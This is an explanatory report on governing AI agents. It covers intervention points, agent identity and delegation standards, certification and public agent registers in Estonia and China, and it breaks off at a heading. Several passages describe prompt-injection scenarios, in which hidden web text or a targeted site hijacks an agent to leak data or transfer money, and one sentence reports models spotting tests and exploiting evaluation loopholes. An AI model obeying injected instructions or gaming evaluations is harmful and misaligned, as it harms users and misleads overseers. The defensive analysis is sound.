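# Technical and Legal Intervention Points for Governing AI Agents

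## How an AI agent acts, and where someone can step in

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in the world towards a goal, with limited human supervision. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket, where a chatbot would only answer questions about flights. Most current agents run on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with software that connects it to a web browser, an email account, a payment card or a programming environment. Because agents act, their errors and misuse can affect people and businesses that never chose to use one, such as a shop, a bank or the recipient of an email. Governing agents largely means finding intervention points, which are places between the model and those affected where someone can observe an action, set conditions on it, stop it, reverse it or penalise it.

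### What counts as an agent

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science, the oldest from 1995, and identified four properties that vary by degree: autonomy, efficacy (how far the system can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses a looser definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. A help-desk bot that can look up an order is an agent under that definition, but probably not under one that requires long, independent pursuit of a goal. A law for "agents" that used the stricter definition would therefore probably not cover the bot.

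There is less disagreement about an agent's parts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists a model, written instructions, a memory, tools, and protocols for communicating with tools and other agents. Developers call the software that connects these parts scaffolding. An agent's tools largely determine what it can access. An agent that can only read a database cannot damage it, while an agent that operates a browser can do almost anything a person can do in one. How much the agent decides for itself depends instead on its instructions and on how often a human has to approve a step.

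An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory, tools and history. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare it to one running copy of a program. This matters because two people can use the same product at once, one to plan a holiday and the other to send scam emails, and only the second person's instance needs to be stopped. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Splitting the work this way can be good practice because, as IMDA points out, each specialised agent can then have its own narrow set of tools and permissions.

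Any agent involves several parties, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the standard names for most of them. The developer builds the model or the software around it. The deployer runs the agent and offers it to users. The user gives the instructions and is usually also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Tool or service providers maintain the outside systems the agent uses, and a computing provider supplies the hardware. Anyone the agent deals with, human or machine, is a counterparty. One company can hold several of these roles, or two companies can share what looks like a single role. For example, when Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its own products, OpenAI was the developer and Microsoft the deployer.

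### Booking a flight

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from London to Lisbon on Friday for no more than £200. The deployer's software adds its standing instructions and any stored information about the user, then sends everything to the model, which often runs at another company. The model returns text and a proposed action, such as a search for Friday's fares. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a loop in which the surrounding software calls the tool only after approving the proposal. The software sends the results back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model chooses a fare. The agent then starts a sub-agent to handle the payment and gives it the chosen fare, the spending limit and access to the user's card. The airline receives a booking request and the bank receives a payment request. If both accept, the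 user receives a ticket by email.

According to OAG's *June 2026* (2026), a newsletter from an aviation data company, the travel platform Mindtrip launched a service in May 2026 in which an agent finds a flight and takes payment inside one conversation. Sabre, a company that distributes airline fares, supplies the prices and the booking connection, and PayPal handles the payment. An agent can also book a flight without such an arrangement. In Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales*, a reporter asked the assistant in the Comet browser to book on Southwest's ordinary website, where the reporter was already logged in. The agent chose the fare class, filled in the passenger's details, paused for confirmation because the reporter had asked it to, and paid with the card stored in the airline account. Such a booking can look to the airline just like one the customer typed.

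| Step | Who can see it | Who can stop it | Who might have to answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives the instruction | User; deployer; the model's provider, if that is another company | User; deployer, by refusing the request | User, for what the instruction asked |
| The agent searches and picks a fare | Deployer; the travel site, but only the queries that reach it | Deployer; travel site, by blocking the traffic; user, if the screen shows progress | Deployer; developer, if a defect caused a bad choice |
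| The agent hands payment to a sub-agent | Whoever runs the sub-agent; the deployer, if it runs both | The same companies; the user may not know that the sub-agent exists | Either deployer; the user who granted the authority |
| The airline receives the booking request | Airline; whoever runs the requesting agent | Airline, by declining | Airline, for the ticket it sells; user, as buyer |
| The bank receives the payment request | Bank; payment network; the airline's payment processor | Any of them, by declining | Bank or payment company; user; deployer |

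Every row depends on the computing provider, which could switch the machines off. But a single flight booking does not stand out from the rest of the provider's load. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues see a role for computing providers mainly in deployments large enough to use a lot of resources.

The parties that know most about what an agent is doing are not always the ones best able to stop it. The deployer sees the most because it runs the agent, though it may choose not to keep records of what it sees. The bank can refuse the payment, but it sees a valid card and an amount, and doesn't know about the £200 ceiling unless someone passes it on. The specification *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, is meant to close that gap. The user approves and signs limits in advance, and the seller and the company holding the card details then check the actual purchase against them. The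 checks run in ordinary deterministic code, so no language model helps decide whether a purchase passes.

However, AP2 does not currently cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, and the flight booking is hardest to follow when an agent hands work to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent runs at a different company, neither company sees the whole task. Stopping the first agent does not necessarily stop the second. Chan and colleagues also noted in 2024 that no one had a method for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent.

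The last column of the table lists parties that might be responsible. Agents are not legal entities, so a person or an organisation has to answer for them, but the available texts differ on which. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* notes that terms and conditions typically move responsibility for the safe use of a tool to the end user. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable. AP2's introduction lists the parties that might be accountable for an incorrect purchase as the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer, the payment provider and the software layer that coordinates them, without choosing among them.

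All of this also assumes that the deployer is someone other than the user. But a user can download a model and run the agent on a home computer, where nobody else can see most of what the first three rows describe. The airline and the bank still receive the agent's requests, which is why proposals for governing agents so often mention services like these.

### What can go wrong, and why testing beforehand misses some of it

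Some harm is deliberate. A fraudster could give the same booking agent a list of stolen cards. Agents reduce the skill and time a criminal needs to commit old crimes, because no human has to guide each step. Other harm comes from malfunction. The agent might book the wrong Friday, or treat text that an attacker has hidden in a web page as an instruction (prompt injection). An agent that works quickly can take several consequential steps before anyone notices.

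Harm spread across many people is harder to catch. If the booking agent slightly favoured airlines that pay its developer, each traveller would lose only a few pounds, and the pattern would show only across many thousands of bookings. Some harms arise only when many agents interact. Automated trading programs amplified one another's reactions in the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. IMDA raises the possibility that pricing agents at competing firms could watch one another and settle on higher prices without being told to collude. Researchers have studied this in simpler pricing algorithms.

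Developers test models before release, and some faults are best fixed at that stage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, where repairing the model once is more reliable than adding a separate safeguard to every product built on it. The same paper argues that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when the model is used in a particular agent, with particular tools, in a particular setting. Users and deployers retrain models, connect them to new services, write new instructions and have them call other agents. The agent that reaches the airline combines the model the developer tested with a browser, a stored card, a paragraph of instructions and a sub-agent, and quite possibly nobody has tested the combination. The problem grows with several agents, because tests of each one may not predict how the group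 behaves.

People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were not simply neglecting it. Testing the model before release would not have revealed either habit. The data cover a single product used mostly by programmers, who can check the agent's work more easily than most people can.

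Even the tests that developers can run have lost some of their value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

### Visibility

If part of the risk appears only when agents are used, someone has to be able to observe that use. Chan and colleagues call this visibility and define it as "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". They distinguish it from explainability, which is about understanding why a system generated a particular output. A bank has visibility if it knows that an agent made a payment, which company runs the agent and which customer it acts for. Explainability would mean understanding why the model preferred the 6 a.m. departure. The bank can do its job without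 that explanation, and even a perfect one would not identify who runs the agent or which customer it acts for.

Even well-placed parties currently see little of what agents do. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which of the requests that business customers send to its models belong to the same agent session, and it could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were real or simulated. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, notes that basic questions, such as who is developing the most impactful systems, still lack clear answers. Identifiers and activity logs are the obvious remedies, but they reduce users' privacy, because a record of everything an agent does is close to a record of its user's day.

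### Three kinds of intervention

One way to intervene is to change the agent itself. A developer can train the model to ask before it spends money, a deployer can write the same rule into the instructions, and either can add a filter for injected text. Chan and colleagues call these system-level interventions. They can stop an error before it affects anything outside the system. But they cover only agents whose developers or deployers adopt them, and nobody knows how to make a model reliably resistant to deliberate manipulation.

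Another approach is to build systems around agents. In a 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that shape how agents interact with the world. They draw a comparison with road safety, where driver training corresponds to work on the agent, and traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras correspond to infrastructure. The people who install traffic lights don't need to know how each driver was trained. In the flight example, a spending limit that the bank enforces holds whether the model is careful, careless or under an attacker's influence, provided that the payment goes through that bank.

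The third is to change legal incentives, so that developers, deployers or users lose money or permission when an agent does harm, or have to take precautions beforehand. Fines, licences and compulsory insurance do this for drivers. Participants in a workshop led by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected much existing law to apply to agents, including contract, tort (the law of civil wrongs), criminal, insurance and agency law (the rules for people who act on another's behalf). They also expected disputes, for instance over what "state of mind" could mean for an agent.

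The boundaries are not strict. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agentic systems and proposed that regulators start with the user interface. If regulators require a button that pauses the agent, for example, developers will have to build the underlying systems that make it work. Some products already make the user watch while the agent is on a financial website, though the researchers concede that a user can watch without paying attention.

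No one kind of intervention achieves much alone. A rule that makes deployers pay for wrongful bookings achieves little if the airline cannot find out which deployer was involved, and a system for identifying deployers may never spread unless a law or a large customer demands it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* distinguishes measures that need wide adoption from those that do not. An identifier on the booking agent is useless until airlines and banks recognise it, but a screen where the user approves the payment, or a way to cancel the ticket afterwards, helps even the first person who has it.

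## Identifying an agent and proving who authorised it

An airline that receives a booking request from an agent may want to know which agent sent it, whether the request really came from that agent, who is responsible for the agent, what the customer allowed it to do, and whether anyone reliable has checked it. These are separate questions, though discussions of "agent identity" often combine them. The answers usually come from different parties, and the airline can have one without the others.

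| Notion | Question | How the airline could have this answer and lack the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which agent is this? | The request carries the label "booking agent 7041", which anyone could have typed. |
| Authentication | Is it really that agent? | A cryptographic check proves that today's request came from the same software as yesterday's. The airline has no idea who runs the software, or for whom. |
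| Identity binding | Who stands behind it? | The agent books through the customer's own logged-in account. The airline knows the customer's name but cannot tell that an agent is acting, or what the customer allowed. |
| Delegation | What may it do for that person? | The agent presents a transferable electronic voucher for one ticket of up to £200. The airline can verify the voucher without learning who holds it. |
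| Certification | What do others vouch for? | An auditor has approved a well-known booking product. The airline cannot tell whether this request comes from that product or from an imitation. |

The distinction between authentication and delegation causes the most confusion. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Heather Flanagan, a consultant who follows internet identity standards, points out that knowing which software made a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it. Flanagan also notes that a service can confirm that an agent has authority for an action without knowing who granted that authority.

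Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating a person or organisation and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the customer's name and release it only for legal action, much as internet providers disclose subscribers' details in criminal investigations. An agent could also be linked to several parties, such as an employee, the manager who reviews the agent's work and an insurer.

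Chan and colleagues use "agent ID" to mean, at minimum, a unique identifier for one agent instance, which can also hold the instance's certificates and bound identities. The rough equivalent in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, is the "agent card", a machine-readable file that lists an agent's name, provider, skills and accepted login methods. The operator writes the card, so a counterparty has to rely on the operator for its accuracy. A card also normally describes a service rather than a single instance, and the service may be running thousands of instances at once.

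Older login systems also do not clearly distinguish a product from one running copy of it. Flanagan reports that engineers discussed this problem in November 2026 at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. If an airline's records identify only the product, the airline cannot block one copy without blocking everyone who uses the product.

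### Signing a web request

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by a line of text that the software sends about itself, or by the IP address its traffic comes from. But anyone can copy the text, and IP addresses change and several users can share one. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, would replace both with a digital signature.

1. The agent's operator generates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
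2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software uses the private key to compute a signature over parts of the request, such as the name of the website and the time.
3. The website fetches the public key and runs a calculation that succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for that exact content.

If someone alters the website's name or the time, the signature check fails. An eavesdropper therefore cannot take a signature meant for an airline and use it at a bank, and an expiry time limits how long it can be reused at the airline.

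South writes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that the method authenticates the platform that runs the agent. The OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains widely used login standards, published the paper in October 2025. The signature identifies a company rather than an individual, so South's comparison of it to a passport is inexact. A traveller planning a holiday and a fraudster using the same product could both send agents with valid signatures from the same company, and neither signature would show that a customer had approved a purchase.

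Even so, it would help identify agents that operate an ordinary browser, which are otherwise nearly impossible to tell apart from their users. In 2025 South reported that Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, was working on the method with the web companies Cloudflare and Vercel. South also warned of a two-tier web in which sites admit identified agents and restrict anonymous ones.

### Short-lived credentials for running software

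The most common way to give an agent access, and the crudest, is to give it a password or key. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people handing agents their own passwords and developers giving agents API keys, which are long strings of characters that let anyone who presents them use a service. A key doesn't prove identity, because a thief can use it as easily as the agent can. Developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where they may remain valid for months.

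The alternative is a short-lived credential that the software must qualify for each time it runs. SPIFFE, an established framework for this, lets a company issue such credentials to its own programs automatically.

1. When the agent's program starts, a helper service on the same machine inspects facts that the program cannot easily fake, such as the account it runs under and the software package it came from.
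2. An identity server compares these facts with entries that the company's administrators have approved.
3. If they match, the server issues a signed credential containing the program's name and an expiry time, perhaps an hour away.
4. The helper obtains a fresh credential before the old one runs out, and the program uses it to prove its identity to other services.

With SPIFFE, no one has to store a permanent secret, and a stolen credential soon becomes useless. But it depends on someone who controls the machines and can vouch for what runs on them. A bank can do that for agents in its own data centre, but an airline cannot inspect a travel start-up's servers or a customer's laptop. South therefore concludes that SPIFFE does not extend naturally to organisations that share no infrastructure.

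An agent's identity is also a less reliable guide to its behaviour than a conventional program's, because the agent can behave differently under the same name after its operator changes the model or the instructions. South therefore proposes adding the model, version and capabilities to the credential, so that a service can consider them before granting access.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

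Most services already let a program act on someone's behalf through OAuth. Anyone who has let an app read their calendar without giving it their password has probably used OAuth, as Flanagan (2026) explains in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*.

To book a flight, the agent would send the customer to the airline's login page. The customer logs in there, so the agent never sees the password. The customer then sees what the agent is asking for and approves it. The airline's authorisation server gives the agent a token, a signed piece of data listing what the holder may do and until when. The agent attaches the token to each booking request, and the airline checks its signature, expiry time and permissions.

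When an agent buys an airline ticket for a customer, many current systems record only that the customer bought it, so the airline can't tell from its records whether a mistake was the agent's or the customer's. South calls for tokens with a "subject" field containing the customer's identifier and a separate "actor" field containing the agent's. If the customer disputes a purchase, the airline can then establish which agent made it and that the agent was acting under that customer's authority.

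Traditional OAuth permissions are coarse, such as "may make bookings", but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express "one ticket to Lisbon on Friday, at most £200". An ordinary token also works for anyone who copies it. With another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, the server ties the token to a private key that the agent holds, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it.

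If the only fare left costs £215, the agent has to go back to the customer, who may be asleep or in a meeting. Another protocol, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets the agent send a request to the customer's phone and continue other work while it waits. This works for occasional exceptions. But NIST and South both expect people who receive constant requests to start approving them by reflex, which makes an approval weak evidence of what the customer wanted.

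None of these tools determines how to translate a user's request into a formal permission. A customer who types "get me to Lisbon on Friday, nothing silly" has not specified a price, so some system, possibly another language model, has to turn the phrase into a number. South suggests having the user approve the plain-language version while ordinary software enforces the formal one. The software would enforce the formal version reliably, even if it was a bad translation of what the user approved.

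### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the customer allows agent A to read Friday's calendar and to buy one ticket from London to Lisbon for up to £200. A finds a fare of £164 and asks agent B, which a ticketing company runs, to make the purchase. B then asks agent C, at a payment company, to handle the payment. If everything works, each agent receives less authority than the one before it, and each grant of authority is added to the record.

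| Agent | What it may do | Chain of authority |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read Friday's calendar; buy one London–Lisbon ticket for up to £200 | Customer → A |
| B | Buy a seat on the chosen flight for up to £164, within the hour | Customer → A → B |
| C | Pay the airline up to £164, once, within ten minutes | Customer → A → B → C |

An agent may not pass on more permissions than it holds. If P(A) is the set of actions A is permitted to take, then P(C) ⊆ P(B) ⊆ P(A), where ⊆ means "is contained in". A request from C to pay £190 should fail even though the customer agreed to £200, because B was never authorised to spend more than £164. Engineers call this narrowing of permissions *scope attenuation*.

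In practice, A can most easily get B working by handing over its own token. B can then read the customer's calendar and spend £200, and if B forwards the token, so can C. An attacker who takes control of C through a hidden instruction can do both, although C needed only to make one payment. The airline's records show only A or the customer, not B or C.

The chain can also break in the opposite way, if B pays from its company's own account and bills the customer later. C then receives a request that names only the ticketing company and omits the £200 limit. Chan and colleagues similarly note that ordinary OAuth tokens each belong to one service and cannot link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it. *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, a guide by the consultancy Infosys, adds that one agent may act for several principals within a single task. B therefore has to attach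 the right traveller's authority to each purchase.

South describes two ways to narrow authority reliably. The first is OAuth Token Exchange, in which agent A asks the authorisation server for a new, weaker token for agent B. The server can refuse, and it can record each agent in the chain. But every handover requires a request to the server, and the receiving service must trust that server's policy. A service that follows the standard also bases its decision only on the current agent and the token's main permissions, and treats the earlier agents in the chain as information.

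The other method lets an agent weaken a token without contacting anyone. In a format called macaroons, the issuer starts with a secret key *k* and a one-way function *H*, one that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. It calculates a first seal, and each new condition produces another seal from the last:

- s₀ = H(*k*, token number)
- s₁ = H(s₀, "chosen flight only")
- s₂ = H(s₁, "at most £164")

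A receives s₀, adds the two conditions and gives B the conditions together with s₂. B can add a ten-minute limit by computing s₃. B cannot remove the £164 limit, because it would need s₁, which it cannot recover from s₂. When the token comes back, the issuer repeats the calculation from *k* and checks that the final seal matches. Only a party that knows *k* can make this check, but a related format, Biscuits, uses public-key signatures so that others can check the token too. The drawback of both formats is that nobody has to report passing a token on, so there may be no list of tokens to cancel if the customer changes their mind.

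All of this is harder when delegation crosses company boundaries. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, an August 2026 discussion draft in the IETF's format, recommends that each step should only be able to narrow authority. It observes that with existing tokens, often only the issuer's own policy enforces this rule, so an outside company cannot verify from the token it receives that the rule was followed. The outside company may also have no prior agreement with the issuer. In the flight example, the payment company would have to decide whether to trust both the airline's login server that issued the permission and the ticketing company that passed it on before accepting it.

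A single step that uses an older authentication method, such as browser cookies or API keys, can also break the chain. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer, asked for guidance on such cases in a May 2026 comment on an IETF proposal (Sweeney, 2026). These cases are ordinary. Travel Weekly's reporter, for example, booked through a logged-in browser session, which has no field for recording the earlier agents.

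Narrow permissions limit the damage from a bad decision without preventing the decision. C can still pay £164 for the wrong seat, but it cannot read the calendar or buy a second ticket, and an investigator can find out who passed the job to whom.

### What is in use and what is still a draft

South judges that current methods work well when one company's agent uses several of that company's tools, because the same administrators control the logins, permissions and machines. The problem of agents that work across the open web remains "largely unsolved". In a March 2026 response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) likewise described a mismatch between the detailed control people expect from identity systems and what organisations have implemented.

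| Mechanism | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, signed tokens, digital certificates | Login and permission | Established and widely used |
| SPIFFE | Credentials for running software | In use, mainly within organisations |
| Token Exchange, Rich Authorization Requests, Proof-of-Possession | Narrower, specific and theft-resistant tokens | Published standards; each service has to add support |
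| Microsoft Entra Agent ID, Okta's agent products | Company registers of agents and their permissions | Commercial products with limited interoperability |
| Web Bot Auth | Signed web requests | IETF proposal with some early adopters |
| WIMSE credentials, Transaction Tokens | Identity and permission across several systems | Drafts |
| Two proposals called AAuth; AIMS | Authorisation and identity management for agents | Drafts |
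| FIDO agent authenticators | Linking a consumer's agent to the consumer | Early work |

NIST has started with the easier cases. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The first phase would cover only agents inside enterprises, leaving out external agents from untrusted sources and therefore the airline's problem. NIST also asked the public basic questions, including how to bind an agent's identity to a human's and how to grant the minimum necessary access to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

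The August post drew on the replies. NIST thinks most of the trouble comes from old bad habits, such as shared passwords and permanent keys, and that companies can fix much of it with standards they already have. It concedes that consumer agents are harder, because a business has little or no control over the agent a customer brings, and it expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in the same series on 27 October, discusses the principles a lasting design should follow. The posts are advice, and the practice guide with worked examples that NIST plans as the end product would also be voluntary.

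In August 2026, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the federal government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

The IETF has many proposals for identifying and authorising agents, but anyone can submit a draft, and discussion by a working group does not make it a standard. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), written after the November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, reports that two independent teams had both called their proposals AAuth. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's version would extend OAuth. Dick Hardt's has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. A third effort, AIMS, is in WIMSE, the IETF group on identity for running software. WIMSE's basic credential format was further along. The IETF's July minutes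 show that it was in final review within the group and that its authors hoped to finish before November.

Traceability across a chain of agents is at an earlier stage, with engineers still defining the problem in 2026 while companies were already selling agents that delegate. In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind requested an IETF session on the subject, arguing that agents acting across several services make it hard to audit what happened and hold anyone accountable. The IETF declined the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), on 6 July, but a session under the same name took place in November. It was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to find out whether a problem is clear enough, and enough people care about it, to justify a working group. The agenda barred presentations of specific solutions and gave the longest slot, 30 minutes, to discussing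 scope and a possible charter.

### Certification and the TRUSTe seal

An agent with a verified identity and valid authority may still be badly built, and certification is meant to address that. Chan and colleagues suggest certificates for claims such as which tools an agent can access, how much autonomy it has and whether it deletes sensitive information after use. Similar schemes on the web have had poor results.

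TRUSTe was the best-known organisation selling privacy seals to websites around the turn of the century. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's membership list with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems signed up for emails, installed downloads and recorded how much spam and unwanted software followed.

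A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

TRUSTe's seal failed this test. It appeared on 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17%) and 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy ones (0.38%). As a result, 5.4% of certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal. The pattern held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups.

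Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which a company with something to hide gains more from an easily obtained badge of honesty than one with a good name does. TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and took fees from the companies it certified. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The untrustworthy share of its members also grew, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman applied recent ratings to the old membership lists, so the trend mostly reflects worse companies joining and cannot show whether existing members got worse.

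TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version circulated. It replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Neither figure shows how certified sites compare with uncertified ones. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe never promised to check. A site could flood its users with email and still comply with the seal's privacy rules. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that users read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He was probably right about that, and an "approved agent" badge would invite the same reading.

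A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better. Three of its 287 certified sites in the sample (1.0%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, which made it slow. It had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

Certifying agents looks harder than certifying websites, because an operator can swap the model, the instructions or the tools the day after an audit, and a counterparty has to know that the certificate belongs to the instance it is dealing with. Certification is most likely to work for narrow claims that a certifier can check. The certificates behind a browser's padlock, for example, mostly attest to control of a web address, not to the honesty of the shop. A certifier could likewise check that an agent cannot make a payment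 without approval, if the deployer enforces that limit outside the model. The claim that an agent is safe is much broader, and Chan and colleagues warn that guarantees about general behaviour may be beyond current science. Edelman's remedies for the seals, making certifiers liable for negligent approvals and publishing the complaints they receive, would also apply to agent certification.

Sometimes a counterparty can check an agent's work instead of its certificate. A company can test code it receives from an unknown agent, and a bank can compare a payment with a signed limit.

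### Identifiers as a target

Chan and colleagues warn that the persistent identifiers they propose can help attackers choose victims. Suppose an attacker learns from a hotel chain's leaked logs that agent 7041 books expensive suites every month and always consults the same small price-comparison site. The attacker now knows that the agent's user is rich, and could plant a hidden instruction on that site to extract information from the agent or induce it to transfer money. Attackers could also steal the identifier or compromise the organisation that issues it.

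Flanagan worries about ordinary tracking by companies. Browsing history shows that someone visited several airline websites, but an agent's instructions could show that the person needs a flight suitable for a particular medical condition, has a fixed budget and is travelling to a job interview they must keep from their employer. Nobody in the transaction needs all of that information, but services that share a common identifier could piece it together.

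One reply is that the status quo is worse, because a thief who steals an agent's API key or its user's password can act immediately, while a thief who learns an identifier protected by a signature can't act with the identifier alone. This is a persuasive argument about theft, but it doesn't address tracking.

Another option is to give the agent a different identifier at each service. OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, already allows this for people. The hotel would know the agent as 7041 and the airline would know it as 9312, so they couldn't match their records. South also points to cryptographic methods that let an agent prove one fact, such as permission to see a medical record, without revealing who it is, but notes that they are still hard to fit into existing standards and regulations.

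Using separate identifiers for each service removes the link between an agent's actions that investigators want. Chan and colleagues hope that agent IDs will reveal when one agent has harmed people on several platforms or has split a harmful task among sub-agents, but neither is visible if an agent has a different ID on every service. An intermediary that holds a table matching the IDs could reconnect the records after a serious incident, though it would itself be an attractive target. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request the information, and on what grounds.

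## Public registers of agents and duties to disclose them

An airline can learn about an agent from signatures and tokens without any government involvement. A government can also set up a register, a list kept by or for the state that links agents to the people or organisations accountable for them. It can also impose a disclosure duty, which requires someone to tell people that they are dealing with an agent. The disclosure need not identify the agent's user, and a register may be open only to officials.

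| Measure | What it requires | What the airline could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Technical identifier | The agent carries a label or signature | Which agent, or which company's software, sent the request |
| Register | Someone enters the agent, or the company that runs it, on an official list | Who is accountable, if the airline may consult the list |
| Disclosure duty | Someone states that an agent is acting | That the customer is not acting in person |
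| Licence | A regulator checks the operator against set conditions before giving permission | That the operator met those conditions when the regulator checked |

Unlike a licence, a pure register records anyone who applies, whether or not they are fit. A register becomes more like a licence when the authority can remove people from it, or when services refuse anyone who isn't listed.

### Estonia's agent code

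In June 2026, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for AI to act on behalf of people, companies and organisations, within limits that others could verify and audit (Government of Estonia, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*). Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, explained in *Built for Delegation* that the plan extends the systems Estonians already use to prove their identity and delegate authority. Ilves said it gives agents no personhood, contrary to some headlines claiming that Estonia would give machines legal rights.

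The resulting bill would let a person register an "agent code". Like the separate agent field that South wants in access tokens, the code would show that software acted for someone. The code would appear in a government office's records, and officials could use a shared register to look up whose software it was.

Estonia's plan to register AI agents was narrowed before it reached the cabinet. In October, Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), citing the broadcaster ERR, reported that the original version would have let both individuals and companies register, with several agents per person. The revised version starts with individuals only and limits each to one agent, and the government will assess the results before going further. This leaves out companies, which are likely to run the most agents.

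Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. No ministry approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body to approve it. Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told ERR that a registered agent would also need strong authentication and a signing method about as secure as the national ID card. Otherwise, people might give broad powers to an agent that is easier to hijack than their own login. His concern is reasonable, because a code without a signature is no better than the bare label "booking agent 7041".

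Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, said the codes would not give agents identities of their own and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This addresses the worry about machine rights but not Ansper's.

Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026, but parliament still has to pass it. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) describes it as an amendment to the Public Information Act that lets people register a code, which suggests that registration would be voluntary. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026), an article in Estonia's Russian-language business press, the bill aims to separate a person's actions from an agent's and to ensure that agents' actions are safe, controlled and linked to a specific person. Supporters called the plan bold, while critics called it a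 PR trick.

A register can link an agent to a person, but safety and control depend more on what a service does when it receives the code. The Estonian Information System Authority's project *Reason Reserve / Aruait* is working on how services should respond, including how a public institution verifies an agent's authority and decides which actions to allow.

### China's interconnection standard

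In June 2026, China issued a standard for agent interconnection that includes a unified identity system. A common identity format lets one company's agent recognise another's, and developers have a commercial reason to adopt it because they want their agents to work with everyone else's. But the system is a register only if an organisation also records which person or company holds each identity. China could take that step more easily than most countries because its Cybersecurity Law has required many internet services to check their users' real identities since 2017.

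### The AI AGENT Act

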